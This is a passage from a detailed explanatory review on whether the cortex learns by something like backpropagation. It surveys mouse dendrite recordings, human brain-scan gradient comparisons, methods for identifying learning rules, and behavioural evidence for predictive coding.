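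Watching an animal improve doesn't show which learning method its brain uses. Galloni and colleagues point out that when learning succeeds, the changes in the brain must by definition have reduced the error. Backpropagation, target learning and trial and error would all do that. To tell them apart, researchers have to record both the signals that reach individual neurons and the changes in those neurons' synapses while an animal is learning.

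## Do neurons receive error signals of the kind backpropagation would need?

Backpropagation gives the output neuron of the two-weight network an error of 1 and the hidden neuron an error of 2. If the cortex learned in a similar way, each neuron should receive an error signal with its own sign and size. Francioni and colleagues looked for such signals in single neurons in mice, and Raugel and colleagues looked for gradients in whole-brain recordings from humans.

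### A task with a known right answer

To recognise an error signal, an experimenter has to know what the neuron should have done, which nobody knows during ordinary behaviour. Valerio Francioni gave MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences the example of someone learning the piano. An experimenter recording from the pianist's brain would see changes that accompany better playing, but couldn't work out from them which neurons to adjust to improve it.

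A brain-computer interface gets around this because the experimenters decide how the neurons affect the outcome. Francioni and colleagues fixed the heads of six mice under a microscope and chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons in each, in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. The neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when the cell fires and calcium enters it. The team randomly split each mouse's chosen neurons into two equal groups, P+ and P−. A computer read their activity 15 times a second and used it to rotate a grating (a striped pattern) on a screen. P+ activity turned the grating towards horizontal, and P− activity turned it back towards vertical. The mouse earned a drop of sugar water if the grating reached horizontal within 28 seconds. The team set the target so that the neurons' activity before training would reach it about half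 the time.

The correct error for each neuron is now a matter of arithmetic. Let T be the difference in activity between the groups that the mouse has to reach, and suppose each group has five neurons:

- remaining error: e = T − (mean of P+ − mean of P−)
- loss: L = ½ e²
- backpropagation's error for each P+ neuron: e/5
- backpropagation's error for each P− neuron: −e/5

The P+ and P− neurons were intermingled and equally active at first, so a mouse couldn't succeed just by making the whole area more active. If the difference between the two groups' activity is 0.5 short of the target, every P+ neuron should get an error signal of 0.1 and every P− neuron one of −0.1.

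In the January 2025 preprint of the study, which *Nature* published a year later, the mice's success rate rose from 63 percent of trials over the first eight days to 80 percent over the next six. They improved mainly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons, while the activity of the P+ neurons stayed about the same.

### Comparing a dendrite with its own cell body

Several theories place a neuron's error in its apical dendrite. Calcium there mostly follows the cell body, however, so a recording from the dendrite alone would mainly show how much the neuron fired. The team therefore recorded each neuron at two depths, near the cell body and just below the point where the apical dendrite spreads into its outermost branches, the tuft. For each neuron they plotted the size of every dendritic event against the size of the matching event near the cell body, and drew the best-fitting straight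 line. They then calculated

residual = measured dendritic event − dendritic event predicted by the line

If the line predicts a dendritic event of 1.0 and the microscope records 1.3, the residual is +0.3 and the team calls the event amplified. If it records 0.8, the residual is −0.2 and the event is attenuated. Earlier experiments in brain slices support interpreting the residual as a sign of extra input to the dendrite. For the same number of spikes, current injected high on the dendrite produced a larger dendritic signal than current injected at the cell body. The residual also fell under anaesthesia, which earlier work suggests reduces feedback to the tuft.

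Some of the residual is certainly noise. The team tried to use the surrounding neurons' activity in the previous two seconds to predict whether an event would be amplified. The prediction was statistically significant in 82 of 466 cases, and in those it was right 61 percent of the time. The mice had at most 60 controlling neurons between them, so the 466 cases must include some of the same neurons on different days.

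### One signal for all neurons, or one for each?

The team divided the task into two-second windows and sorted them by whether the error was falling or rising. A scalar teaching signal should shift the residuals of both groups in the same direction, and a vectorized one in opposite directions. These were the average residuals, in standard deviations:

| | Error falling | Error rising |
|---|---|---|
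| P+ neurons | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| P− neurons | −0.14 | 0.05 |

As the error went from rising to falling, the residual went up in P+ neurons and down in P− neurons. A scalar signal acting in the same way on every dendrite can't produce these opposite changes. The groups differ by only about 0.15 standard deviations in each column. The preprint reports tiny p-values, but it counts neurons again on each day of recording, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The consistency across mice is more reassuring. All six showed the pattern, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if its direction were random in each mouse.

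This task needs only the simplest kind of vectorized error signal. The grating could move in only one way, so the brain could have used a single number, delivered with a plus sign to one group of neurons and a minus sign to the other. Backpropagation in a network with many outputs needs much more, because each hidden neuron's error is its own weighted mixture of all the output errors. Greedy, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*, propose a theory in which feedback from other cortical areas controls bursts of spikes, and through them the changes at synapses. They predict that inhibitory interneurons limit how many independent dimensions the error feedback can have, which might explain why the density of interneurons varies across the cortex. One could test how rich the signal is by having a mouse control two gratings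 at once, with some neurons affecting both.

### Reward, outcome and the effect of inhibition

The team also tested whether the residuals carried information about success. They used a classifier to predict, from the residuals of all the recorded neurons, whether the mouse reached the target or ran out of time. Using the two seconds after the trial ended, the classifier was right 63 percent of the time, against 52 percent when the team shuffled the labels. Using the two seconds before the end, it was right 57 percent of the time, against 49 percent with shuffled labels.

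These results are weaker evidence of teaching than the opposite signs. The mouse saw a frozen horizontal grating after a success and a black screen after a failure, so the classifier could have been detecting a response to the picture. Before the end of a successful trial, the grating was approaching the target and the mouse may have been expecting its reward, which could also have affected the neurons. Moberg, Garibbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Distinct roles of cortical layer 5 subtypes in associative learning* that, as training went on, one class of layer 5 neurons in the touch cortex of mice began to ramp up their activity ahead of an expected reward. Neither vision nor expectation easily explains why two randomly chosen groups of neurons should respond in opposite ways.

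To find out whether learning depends on the dendritic signals, the team used light to activate interneurons in layer 1 that inhibit apical dendrites. The difference between P+ and P− neurons disappeared, and the classifiers did no better than chance. The mice didn't learn, succeeding on 51 percent of early trials and 56 percent of late ones, neither reliably above the chance level of 50 percent.

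Francioni and colleagues conclude that computation in the tuft is necessary for the mice to improve. But the light used for inhibition also cut the rate of calcium events near the cell body to about a fifth. The team had reset the target with the light on, so the task wasn't harder at the start, but the reduced activity may have left the mice with less to learn from. The experiment shows that learning depends on something this inhibition disrupts, which may or may not be the error signal. A more convincing test would reverse the signal in one group of neurons while keeping overall activity the same, and check whether those neurons then learned the wrong thing.

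### Changes in error and errors are different signals

The residuals followed changes in the error, not its size. Backpropagation's error for a P+ neuron is e/5, which stays positive while the grating is short of the target, whichever way it is turning. If e falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then climbs back, that neuron's error goes from 0.1 to 0.08 and back to 0.1. But the residual in P+ neurons rose while the error was falling and dropped while it was climbing. The method would have missed a constant push on a neuron, because the fitted line absorbs each neuron's average, but it should have detected a push that grew with the error.

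The pattern might also have an explanation unrelated to errors. The error falls exactly when P+ neurons become more active or P− neurons become less active, so any dendritic input that accompanies rising activity among related neurons would produce the same pattern. The team ruled out the simplest version of this explanation by repeating the analysis on neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of window, and the pattern remained. However, they also found it in neurons outside both groups whose activity was correlated with that of P+ or P− neurons.

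Those other neurons had no direct effect on the grating. Some may have affected it indirectly, by exciting the neurons that did, and backpropagation would then give them errors too. Alternatively, the dendritic signals may have reflected which neurons tend to be active together. The preprint leaves open how much the signals guide changes at synapses and how much they contribute to the cortex's ongoing computation. It also suggests that they could contain a target for the cell body, which would fit a form of target propagation as well as it fits backpropagation.

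Nobody knows where the signals come from, either. They could come from higher cortical areas, chemicals such as dopamine, or excitation and inhibition within the retrosplenial cortex itself. Only feedback from later stages of processing would resemble how errors travel in backpropagation.

The experiment also does not test the hardest part of credit assignment. The controlling neurons acted directly on the grating, so they correspond to the output neuron in the two-weight network. Backpropagation is mainly useful one step further back, where the hidden neuron's error depends on w₂.

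However, the mice could learn which way each neuron turned the grating only by watching the screen, whereas backpropagation takes the forward weights as given. The connections between the neurons and the grating existed only in a computer, and the team had assigned them at random, so no feedback pathway in the brain could have mirrored them in advance. A trial-and-error rule could discover each neuron's effect, and so could a brain that first learned a model of the interface and then used it to work out errors.

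### What other dendrites do during learning

Results from the touch cortex suggest a simpler signal. In an October 2024 preprint, *Unsigned temporal difference errors in cortical L5 dendrites during learning*, Schoenfeld, Kollmorgen and colleagues tracked activity in the dendritic tufts of layer 5 neurons in eight mice learning to tell coarse sandpaper from smooth with their whiskers. Some branches responded to the reward while it was still unexpected and responded less as the mice improved. Others responded increasingly to the touch that predicted the reward. Even in expert mice, activity in the tufts barely differed between the two textures.

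The preprint matches both kinds of response to parts of the temporal-difference error, a quantity from reinforcement learning that measures how far events depart from the reward a learner expected. The match works only if one drops the sign:

- response to a surprising outcome = |reward received − reward expected|
- response to a predictive event = |change in the reward expected|

Suppose a mouse expects a reward of 0.2 and gets 1. The unsigned prediction error, which is the size of the difference, is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the mouse expects 0.8 and gets nothing. This signal indicates that something important has happened, but not whether the neuron receiving it should become more or less active.

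Schoenfeld, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling unsigned temporal difference errors in apical dendrites of L5 neurons*, suggest that this is enough. In their model, the brain broadcasts a signal that marks important moments, and a local rule at the apical synapses then strengthens the response of neurons that carried relevant information. They offer this as an alternative to "transmitting neuron-specific signed errors". As in the interface experiment, inhibiting the apical dendrites stopped mice from learning, even though the inhibition was limited to the time of the outcome.

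The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. In the texture task, nobody knew which neurons should become more active, so signals with different signs in different neurons would have looked like unexplained variation. The brain-computer interface was meant to remove this difficulty. The texture results show that tufts carry an unsigned signal, and the model shows how that signal could support learning, but neither rules out signed signals in the same dendrites. An unsigned broadcast alone doesn't explain the opposite signs in P+ and P− neurons. The cortex might use both kinds of signal, or the kind might vary between areas.

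A third group, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), set out to separate errors from the animal's response to them in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*. They trained mice to lick one of two water spouts depending on a tone, while recording from layer 5 neurons in a part of the frontal cortex that helps plan movement. They then moved both spouts a millimetre to the right, which put the left spout in the way of the old rightward lick. The proportion of right-hand trials on which a mouse aimed right but hit the left spout rose from 6 to 42 percent. After 54 percent of these misses, the mouse tried again with a lick aimed further to the right. After the rest, it gave up or licked in the wrong direction.

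Both kinds of trial began with the same action and the same failure, so a signal that only reported the error should have appeared in both. A small set of tufts was strongly active when the mouse corrected itself and much less active when it didn't. On the team's measure, tuft activity reached 0.76 on corrected trials and 0.12 on abandoned ones, and the 0.12 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Activity in the cell bodies did not differ in this way between the two kinds of trial.

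This looks unlike backpropagation, which calculates an error from the output and the target without waiting for the learner's next action. However, the mice may have given up on some trials because they hadn't noticed the miss, in which case their brains would have had no error to send. The timing is compatible with a teaching signal, because the tuft signal peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick typically made contact, too late for most of it to have caused the correction.

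Scheib and colleagues didn't test whether the signal causes learning, and they recorded tufts and cell bodies on alternate days without matching them cell by cell. In comments published by *eLife*, one reviewer noted that the mice barely improved at the task, with errors falling only from about 42 to 38 percent. The team replied that the right spout may have become harder to reach. The link between this tuft signal and learning is still a conjecture. The tufts mostly followed the tones that cued the mouse's response, so a signal in an apical dendrite need not be an error signal.

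### Searching human brains for gradients

Raugel and colleagues worked at the opposite scale. Earlier research had compared the forward activity of trained networks with brain activity, and they extended the method to gradients. They showed an image to a network, ran backpropagation, and recorded the gradient at each layer. They then fitted a linear formula to predict a person's brain response to the same image from the gradients, and scored it by how well its predictions correlated with responses to images not used in the fitting.

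The brain data came from two existing collections. In one, eight people each viewed 10,000 scenes in a scanner with a strong 7-tesla magnet while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured changes in blood flow, which show where activity occurs. In the other, four other people viewed 22,500 images while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded their brains' magnetic fields, which show when activity occurs. The team used eight vision models and examined one, DINOv3, layer by layer.

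The researchers expected that if the visual cortex carried out backpropagation with a separate backward stream of activity, gradients would predict brain responses, but later than forward activity does. They also expected each layer's gradient to match the same part of the cortex as its forward activity. Because backpropagation calculates the gradients of the deepest layers first, those should match the brain before the gradients of the shallow layers.

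The first expectation held for all eight models. Gradients even improved predictions that already used forward activity, mostly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. This doesn't mean that the brain was computing errors. The team compressed the forward activity to 300 numbers and allowed only linear predictions. Gradients are calculated from the network's forward activity in a complicated way, so they contain information about the image in a new form and could have supplied features that this summary had lost.

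The gradients didn't match the brain in the order backpropagation would predict, in either space or time. For forward activity in DINOv3, areas further from the primary visual cortex tended to match deeper layers, with a correlation of 0.35. For gradients the correlation was −0.27, so more distant areas tended to match shallower layers. In the MEG recordings, forward activity in shallow layers matched the brain earlier than forward activity in deep layers. The gradients of all layers matched best at the same time as the last layer's forward activity.

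The timing result is more persuasive than the spatial one. The correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation between areas, and its p-value of 0.04 is close to the usual cut-off. Even the forward correlation, which replicates earlier work, accounts for only about 12 percent.

### Why the brain might hide a backward pass from this test

The people in these experiments had little to learn, since they were adults who had been recognising objects for decades. The MEG volunteers kept their eyes still and pressed a button whenever an artificially generated image appeared among the photographs, while those in the fMRI scanner said whether they had seen each picture before. Raugel and colleagues found that the extra contribution of gradients in DINOv3 peaked after 10,000 of 500,000 training steps and then declined. If brains behave similarly, adults looking at ordinary photographs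 are poor subjects in which to look for visual error signals. *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites* (2024) gives another reason for caution. It reports that training with rewards made dendritic tufts in the touch cortex of mice more selective, while repeated exposure to the same stimuli did not.

The loss came from the models, and nobody knows what loss, if any, the visual cortex minimises. DINOv3 learns by making one network's output match that of a slowly changing copy of itself. For other models the team used the error in reconstructing an image, or its similarity to a caption. Gradients depend on the loss even when forward activity doesn't. In the two-weight network, activities of 0.5 and 1 give errors of 2 and 1 if the target is 2, but −2 and −1 if the target is 0. A linear formula could compensate for a sign that flips for every image, but not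 for a brain whose errors are large for different images than the model's. A brain could therefore use backpropagation exactly and still fail to match DINOv3's gradients.

Limited resolution is another problem, as the paper acknowledges. In these data, neither fMRI nor MEG can distinguish the layers of the cortex, let alone a dendrite from its cell body. The team also reduced the MEG recordings to one sample every 33 milliseconds, so a fast backward sweep could look simultaneous. But the same recordings did show the forward order, so a backward sweep would have to be faster or fainter than the forward one to go undetected.

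Some theories predict no separate sweep. In the dendritic models that Francioni and colleagues call single-phase, forward signals and feedback are present at once, so errors at every level could exist together, much as the MEG result suggests. But these theories still predict that an area's errors will be found in that area, so the reversed order in space would be a problem for them too if better data confirmed it.

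### How the mouse and human results fit together

The signals in the mice would have been almost invisible in a human fMRI scan, because P+ and P− neurons lay side by side and each point in the image averages over many cells. If half the dendrites at that point rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, the average doesn't change. A scalar signal would survive the averaging because it moves all the dendrites in the same direction. Whole-brain recordings are therefore better at detecting scalar teaching signals, which the mouse experiment found insufficient, than the neuron-specific signals that backpropagation needs.

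The human result doesn't overturn the mouse result, and together they reduce the range of plausible theories a little. The mouse result counts against theories in which the cortex learns only from one uniform signal, and the human recordings count against theories in which each image triggers a large, separate wave of error activity from higher visual areas back to lower ones. Theories that keep feedback in the dendrites while forward activity continues are compatible with the mouse result and with the timing in humans. These include both approximations to backpropagation and forms of target learning, and neither study gives much reason to prefer one to the other.

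Neither study followed an error from one stage of processing to the one before it. An experimenter could try this by letting neurons in one area control the grating while recording dendrites in a second area that sends signals to the first. If the brain uses backpropagation, a neuron in the second area should get a positive error if it mainly excites P+ neurons and a negative error if it mainly excites P− neurons. The error should be larger, in either direction, if the neuron's connections are stronger. Testing this would also require measuring the connections between the two areas.

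## Can recordings or behaviour show which learning rule a brain uses?

Nobody has yet followed an error signal from one brain area back to the one before it. Researchers can instead try to infer the learning rule from its effects, such as changes in neural activity or behaviour. This works only if different rules have measurably different effects, a condition statisticians call identifiability.

### What every successful rule has in common

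Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) showed in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that a very wide class of learning rules that work would pass a loose test of whether measured changes in a brain's synapses follow the gradient.

Let g be the downhill direction, which is minus the gradient of the loss, and let Δ be the update that some learning rule makes. Both are lists with one number per weight, and their inner product, Δ · g, is the sum of the products of matching entries. For a small enough step along Δ, the loss falls by roughly the step size times Δ · g. The update therefore lowers the loss if Δ · g is positive, which means that Δ points within 90 degrees of g, and raises it if Δ · g is negative.

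One can write any update that passes this test as Δ = Mg, where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. Positive definite means that xᵀMx is above zero for every x except zero, so M can stretch, shrink and tilt g but can't turn it by 90 degrees or more. One such matrix is

M = ΔΔᵀ/(Δ · g) + I − ggᵀ/(g · g)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list of numbers unchanged. When M multiplies g, the first term gives Δ, because the factor Δᵀg cancels the denominator, and the other two terms give g − g = 0. M is also positive definite. For any x, the last two terms contribute the squared length of the part of x at right angles to g. That is zero only if x lies along g, and then the first term is positive because Δ · g is positive. Shoji and colleagues construct the matrix that turns the update into the downhill direction, which amounts to swapping Δ and g.

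In the two-weight network, g = (2, 0.5), and the rules give these results:

| Rule | Update direction for (w₁, w₂) | Inner product with g | Angle to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0° |
| Predictive coding | (0.4, 0.18) | 0.89 | 10° |
| Feedback alignment, b = 1 | (1, 0.5) | 2.25 | 13° |
| Feedback alignment, b = −1 | (−1, 0.5) | −1.75 | 139° |

For feedback alignment with b = 1, the formula gives a matrix with 0.503 and 1.052 on the diagonal and −0.013 in the other two entries. Multiplying (2, 0.5) by this matrix gives (1, 0.5), apart from rounding. With b = −1, no such matrix exists because the first step increases the loss.

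Even that rule counts as effective if we judge it over a longer period. Shoji and colleagues call a rule effective if the loss is lower after some fixed time, even if it rises in between, because the loss averaged over a moving window of that length then falls steadily. With b = −1, the loss in the two-weight network eventually falls to zero, so a long enough window would cover the early rise. In their own example, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits by feedback alignment, and its loss went up and down from step to step while the average fell.

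Finding gradient-like changes in a brain would therefore show only that it learns, not that it uses backpropagation. The size of the angle is more informative than the sign. In a network with a billion weights, a random direction is typically about two thousandths of a degree away from a right angle to g, so an angle of 13 degrees would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But trial and error, which never calculates a gradient, can also get close to g on average. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, argue that biological learning may be better understood as this kind of trial and error. Measuring the angle would also require knowing g, which depends on the brain's loss and on all the connections between a synapse and the output.

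Many effective learning rules might produce the similarities that some recent studies have found between brains and networks trained by gradient descent. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2026) reports that such networks predicted how neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area important for recognising objects, changed after monkeys trained on objects. The paper uses gradient descent to work out how a system should change to do its task better, and adds that the biological mechanism may differ. University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026) describes networks and mice that learned similar timing tasks. Both developed similar patterns of activity and did better on the hard task if they had started with an easier one.

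### Identifying the rule from simulated recordings

Rules that all lower the loss may still differ in how activity and weights develop along the way. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, tested this on artificial networks, where the experimenter knows the right answer. They trained 1,056 networks, each with one of four rules:

- gradient descent with momentum, which uses backpropagation and carries over part of each previous step;
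- Adam, which also uses backpropagation but adapts the step size for each weight;
- feedback alignment;
- information alignment, which gives the backward path its own weights and trains them with a local rule.

The team trained the networks, which had ten architectures, on four tasks, three with images and one with spoken words. They saved each network at 21 points during training and measured three things in every layer. The weights stood for synaptic strengths and the activations for firing rates. The third was how much a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly, which stood for experiments that stimulate one neuron and record from another. The team reduced each measurement to a few summary statistics, such as the average and the spread, so nobody needed to track individual neurons.

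They then trained classifiers to identify the rule from these statistics, a task where guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The best classifier, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), "hardly mistakes" one rule for another, and it did nearly as well on architectures that were not in its training data. Most errors were between momentum and Adam, which use the same gradient and differ only in how they use it to update the weights.

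Real recordings are noisy and cover few neurons, so Nayebi and colleagues also added noise and discarded most of the units. In this harder test, the classifier only had to distinguish feedback alignment from information alignment in one architecture. Statistics from the activity of several hundred units were the most robust, while a little noise made the weights much less useful. Measurements spread across training also worked better than the same number taken close together. The team therefore recommends recording the activity of several hundred neurons at wide intervals while an animal learns.

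In the test with noise, the classifier could have recognised the step sizes instead of the feedback. The feedback alignment networks used Adam's step sizes, with a base rate of 0.001, while information alignment used the same base rate as momentum, 0.125 in this architecture. Step sizes can't explain all of the results, because classifiers also separated information alignment from momentum when the two had the same base rate and reached similar accuracy.

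A more serious difficulty is that the classifier can only choose from the four rules on its list. If a brain used another rule, such as target learning, the classifier would still name one of the four, perhaps with confidence. It also has to be trained on examples whose rule is known, and we don't know the rule for any brain. An experimenter would have to train it on artificial networks and assume that it works on brains too. The team's results give some reason to doubt this, because performance dropped most when a classifier trained on one kind of task was tested on networks that had learned in a different way, for example without labels. A mouse brain differs from all of these networks much more than they differ from one another.

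Nayebi and colleagues also describe a 2015 study in which Lim and colleagues tried to infer a learning rule from recordings of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques looking at new and familiar images. Lim's team assumed that the synapses followed a Hebbian rule and estimated its details, which is easier than finding out whether the rule is Hebbian.

Recordings of neural activity could not distinguish some pairs of learning rules, even in principle. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* (2023) points out that theorists have designed circuits with biologically plausible wiring that learn through exactly the same sequence of changes as gradient descent. An experimenter could tell such a circuit from one that uses backpropagation only by finding the wiring or the teaching signals. The paper leaves open whether other plausible rules lead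 to different activity.

### Using a brain-machine interface to expose a bias

Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, worked out in advance how each of two learning rules should change a network's activity, so they did not need labelled examples to train a classifier.

Their simulated monkey moves a cursor to one of four targets. A recurrent network, whose neurons connect back to one another, represents its motor cortex, and a set of weights called the decoder turns the neurons' activity into cursor movements. Once the network can do the task, the experimenter switches to a new decoder and the network has to learn again. One version of the network uses a supervised rule, which sends the cursor's error back to each neuron according to an internal estimate of how that neuron moves the cursor. The other learns by trial and error from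 a reward given as a single number.

A brain cannot immediately know the new decoder, so the supervised rule's estimate of it will be partly wrong, and the rule will push activity in a biased direction. Trial and error needs no such estimate. Its individual updates are noisy, but they follow the true gradient on average if the noise is equally strong in all neurons and independent between them.

Suppose neuron A moves the cursor by 1 for each unit of activity and neuron B moves it by 0.5, but the brain's estimate swaps these values. When the cursor falls short, trial and error will on average raise A twice as much as B, while the supervised rule will raise B twice as much as A. The supervised rule still reduces the error, as trial and error does, because the inner product of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) is 1, which is positive. An experimenter who chose the decoder knows each neuron's true effect,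 and can still tell the two rules apart by which neuron's activity rises more.

In a recurrent network, activity at each moment also depends on activity just before, so the method compares how activity flows:

1. Before and after learning, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's next state from its present one. The difference between the two formulas is the observed change.
2. Predict the change under each rule, using activity and errors from the middle of training. The prediction for trial and error uses the true decoder, and the prediction for the supervised rule uses the brain's estimate of it.
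3. For each recorded state, calculate the cosine of the angle between the observed and the predicted change, then average over all states. The rule with the higher average wins.

In the basic simulations, this method picked the right rule as long as the brain's estimate of the decoder differed enough from the true decoder. An experimenter would have to infer that estimate, as Portes and colleagues did from the network's activity under the old decoder. The mouse experiment by Francioni and colleagues also had a known decoder, but applying the method there would require inferring the mouse brain's estimate of it.

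The simulations also showed the method's limits. If the supervised rule gradually corrects its estimate, the method can distinguish the two rules only early in learning. If the brain's estimate also controls strong feedback that drives the neurons directly, the method can misclassify trial and error as supervised learning. And if the noise varies in only a few directions, the method can't reliably identify the supervised rule.

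In this experiment, trial and error stays closer to the gradient than the other rule does, so someone who took closeness to the gradient as a sign of backpropagation would draw the wrong conclusion. The method also could not distinguish trial and error from exact backpropagation, because a brain that somehow had a perfect copy of the decoder would show no bias either.

Portes and colleagues acknowledge that brains could use many other rules. They see these two as examples of broader classes, rules with and without an internal model for assigning credit, and an additional test with a different biased rule gave similar results. But the method can't show that the answer is neither, because it compares two averages that mean little on their own. Several kinds of learning may also happen at once, in the motor cortex, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia. Nobody has yet shown that the method works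 on real neurons.

### Comparing trained networks with brain scans

Another approach compares the results of learning rather than the process. Researchers train identical networks with different learning rules, show them the same images that people viewed in a scanner, and check which network's responses are most like the people's brain activity.

Researchers often compare networks with brains using representational similarity analysis (RSA). For every pair of images, RSA measures how different the network's two responses are, and does the same for a brain area. It then checks whether the pairs with the most different responses in the network also have the most different responses in the brain area. The score is a correlation, so 1 means that the pairs rank in the same order in both, and 0 means no relation.

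*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, April 2026) compared backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding, spike-timing-dependent plasticity and an untrained network in this way. The trained networks learned to classify small photographs, and the brain data came from three people who saw 720 images. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained network scored 0.053 and backpropagation 0.022, a difference of 0.031 (95 percent confidence interval 0.019 to 0.043). In IT, no two of the five networks differed by more than chance could explain.

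Leutenegger's later papers show that the V1 result depends on choices in the analysis, and *Untrained CNNs* now carries a note that its central result is not robust. If the V1 result had held up, it would have suggested that a network's architecture makes it resemble early visual cortex and that learning reduces the resemblance.

One of those choices was image size. The networks were trained on images 32 pixels wide but tested on images 224 pixels wide. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, August 2026) found that the untrained network's lead fell from 0.030 to −0.001 when the test images were also 32 pixels wide, and that each image's average brightness alone scored 0.054 in V1, as high as the untrained network.

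A second choice was how to prepare the scans. Some points in a brain area respond more than others to every image. If the analysis leaves this common pattern in, the brain's responses to two images that both evoke a strong response will look alike, whatever the images show. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the untrained network's lead mainly to this effect. In a second collection of scans, from eight people, the untrained network led by 0.116 with the common pattern left in. Removing the structure due to response strength from both the network and the brain data left the untrained network 0.009 behind.

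The November paper reports 28 distinct analyses of the original scans. Five favoured the untrained network, nine favoured backpropagation, and 14 were undecided. Leutenegger also used a different method, fitting a formula to predict each point's response from the network's features. Backpropagation did better by this method than the untrained network and the other three rules. But a simple description of each image's brightness and contrast predicted V1's responses better than any network, so backpropagation's lead is weak evidence about how V1 learns.

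Tracking the networks during training did not give a clearer answer. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, May 2026) measured similarity to the brain at eight points and reported that predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity preserved the resemblance to V1 better than backpropagation. That difference came from a software fault in how the study measured those two networks. After the fault was fixed, predictive coding's score fell by 0.040 during training and backpropagation's by 0.031. Even this decline depends on the analysis, since backpropagation's score ends above the untrained network's when the network's units are first put on a common scale.

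### Why similar representations say little about the rule

Better scans and an agreed analysis would solve some of these problems. A more basic problem would remain, because different learning rules can produce the same representation, and networks can share a representation before they learn anything.

The two-weight network is an extreme case. Training it in very small steps until the output reaches its target gives these weights:

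| Rule | w₁ | w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Backpropagation | 0.93 | 2.15 | 2 |
| Feedback alignment, b = 1 | 0.88 | 2.26 | 2 |
| Feedback alignment, b = −1 | −2.43 | −0.82 | 2 |

If each network receives the inputs 1, 2 and 4, the hidden neuron's responses to two of these inputs differ by 1, 2 or 3 times the size of w₁, depending on the pair. Ranked by this difference, the three pairs have the same order in all four networks, so a comparison of ranks gives all four the same score against any brain. Larger networks can differ more, but their architecture and training data still shape their representations, whatever the learning rule.

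A difference in scores would also be hard to interpret, because the rules don't learn equally well. In the April study, backpropagation classified 75 percent of new photographs correctly, predictive coding 57 percent and feedback alignment 39 percent. If backpropagation's network looks more like a brain, that may be because it is better at recognising objects, as brains are, and not because brains learn by backpropagation. Separating the two explanations would require comparing networks that perform equally well.

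The networks also have to be fair examples of their rules. In Leutenegger's predictive coding network, training changed the first layer's weights by only about 2 percent and left the third layer's unchanged. The April study compared IT with a layer that was trained by backpropagation even in the predictive coding and spike-timing networks, because those rules trained only the earlier layers. That alone could make the networks look similar when compared with IT, and the IT data were too unreliable to reveal small differences.

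As in the search for gradients, the scans came from adults, who had little left to learn. Nayebi and colleagues cite earlier work by Kunin and colleagues, who found that averaged responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of adult macaques could not distinguish many classes of learning rules, even within a single architecture. Those responses were recorded directly from neurons, so the blurring in brain scans can't be the only obstacle.

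### Patterns of learning in behaviour

Behaviour can show what a learner changes after a single mistake, which representations at the end of training do not show. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that people and animals make the kinds of changes that predictive coding predicts and backpropagation does not.

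Song and colleagues' argument depends on whether activity or weights change first. In backpropagation, the weights change first and different activity follows. In predictive coding, activity first settles into a new state, and the weights then change to make that state easier to reach. They call this prospective configuration.

They give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. Suppose a single hidden neuron, driven by the sight of the river, feeds both a sound neuron and a smell neuron, and that the input and all three weights are 1. Only the prediction of sound is wrong. Backpropagation weakens the hidden neuron's connection to the sound neuron, but it also weakens the connection from sight to the hidden neuron, which the smell prediction needs. In predictive coding,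 the hidden neuron's activity first drops from 1 to about 0.67. At that level the smell neuron receives too little input, so its connection grows and makes up for most of the loss. With step sizes chosen so that both rules make the same progress on sound, one update gives:

| | Sound (target 0) | Smell (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After backpropagation, step size 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
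| After predictive coding, step size 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

To compare the rules with human behaviour, the team used data from an earlier experiment on movement. People moved a stick to a target while something pushed it off course. The push went one way when the background was blue and the opposite way when it was red. After a period without pushes, each person had a single test trial. The experimenters measured how strongly the person compensated on a blue background just before and just after that trial.

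The key test combined a red background with the plus push. After this trial, people's compensation on blue changed substantially, and by more than it did after a trial with a blue background and a minus push. A learner that linked the push only to the colour on the screen would have learned nothing about blue from the red trial. People behaved as if they had inferred from the plus push that they were really in the blue situation.

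Song and colleagues reproduced this with a small network that has one hidden neuron for each situation. On the test trial, the neuron for the blue situation is silent at first, so backpropagation leaves its outgoing weights unchanged. In predictive coding, the plus push activates the blue neuron through a connection formed during training, and its outgoing weights then change. Larger networks with general connections gave the same result.

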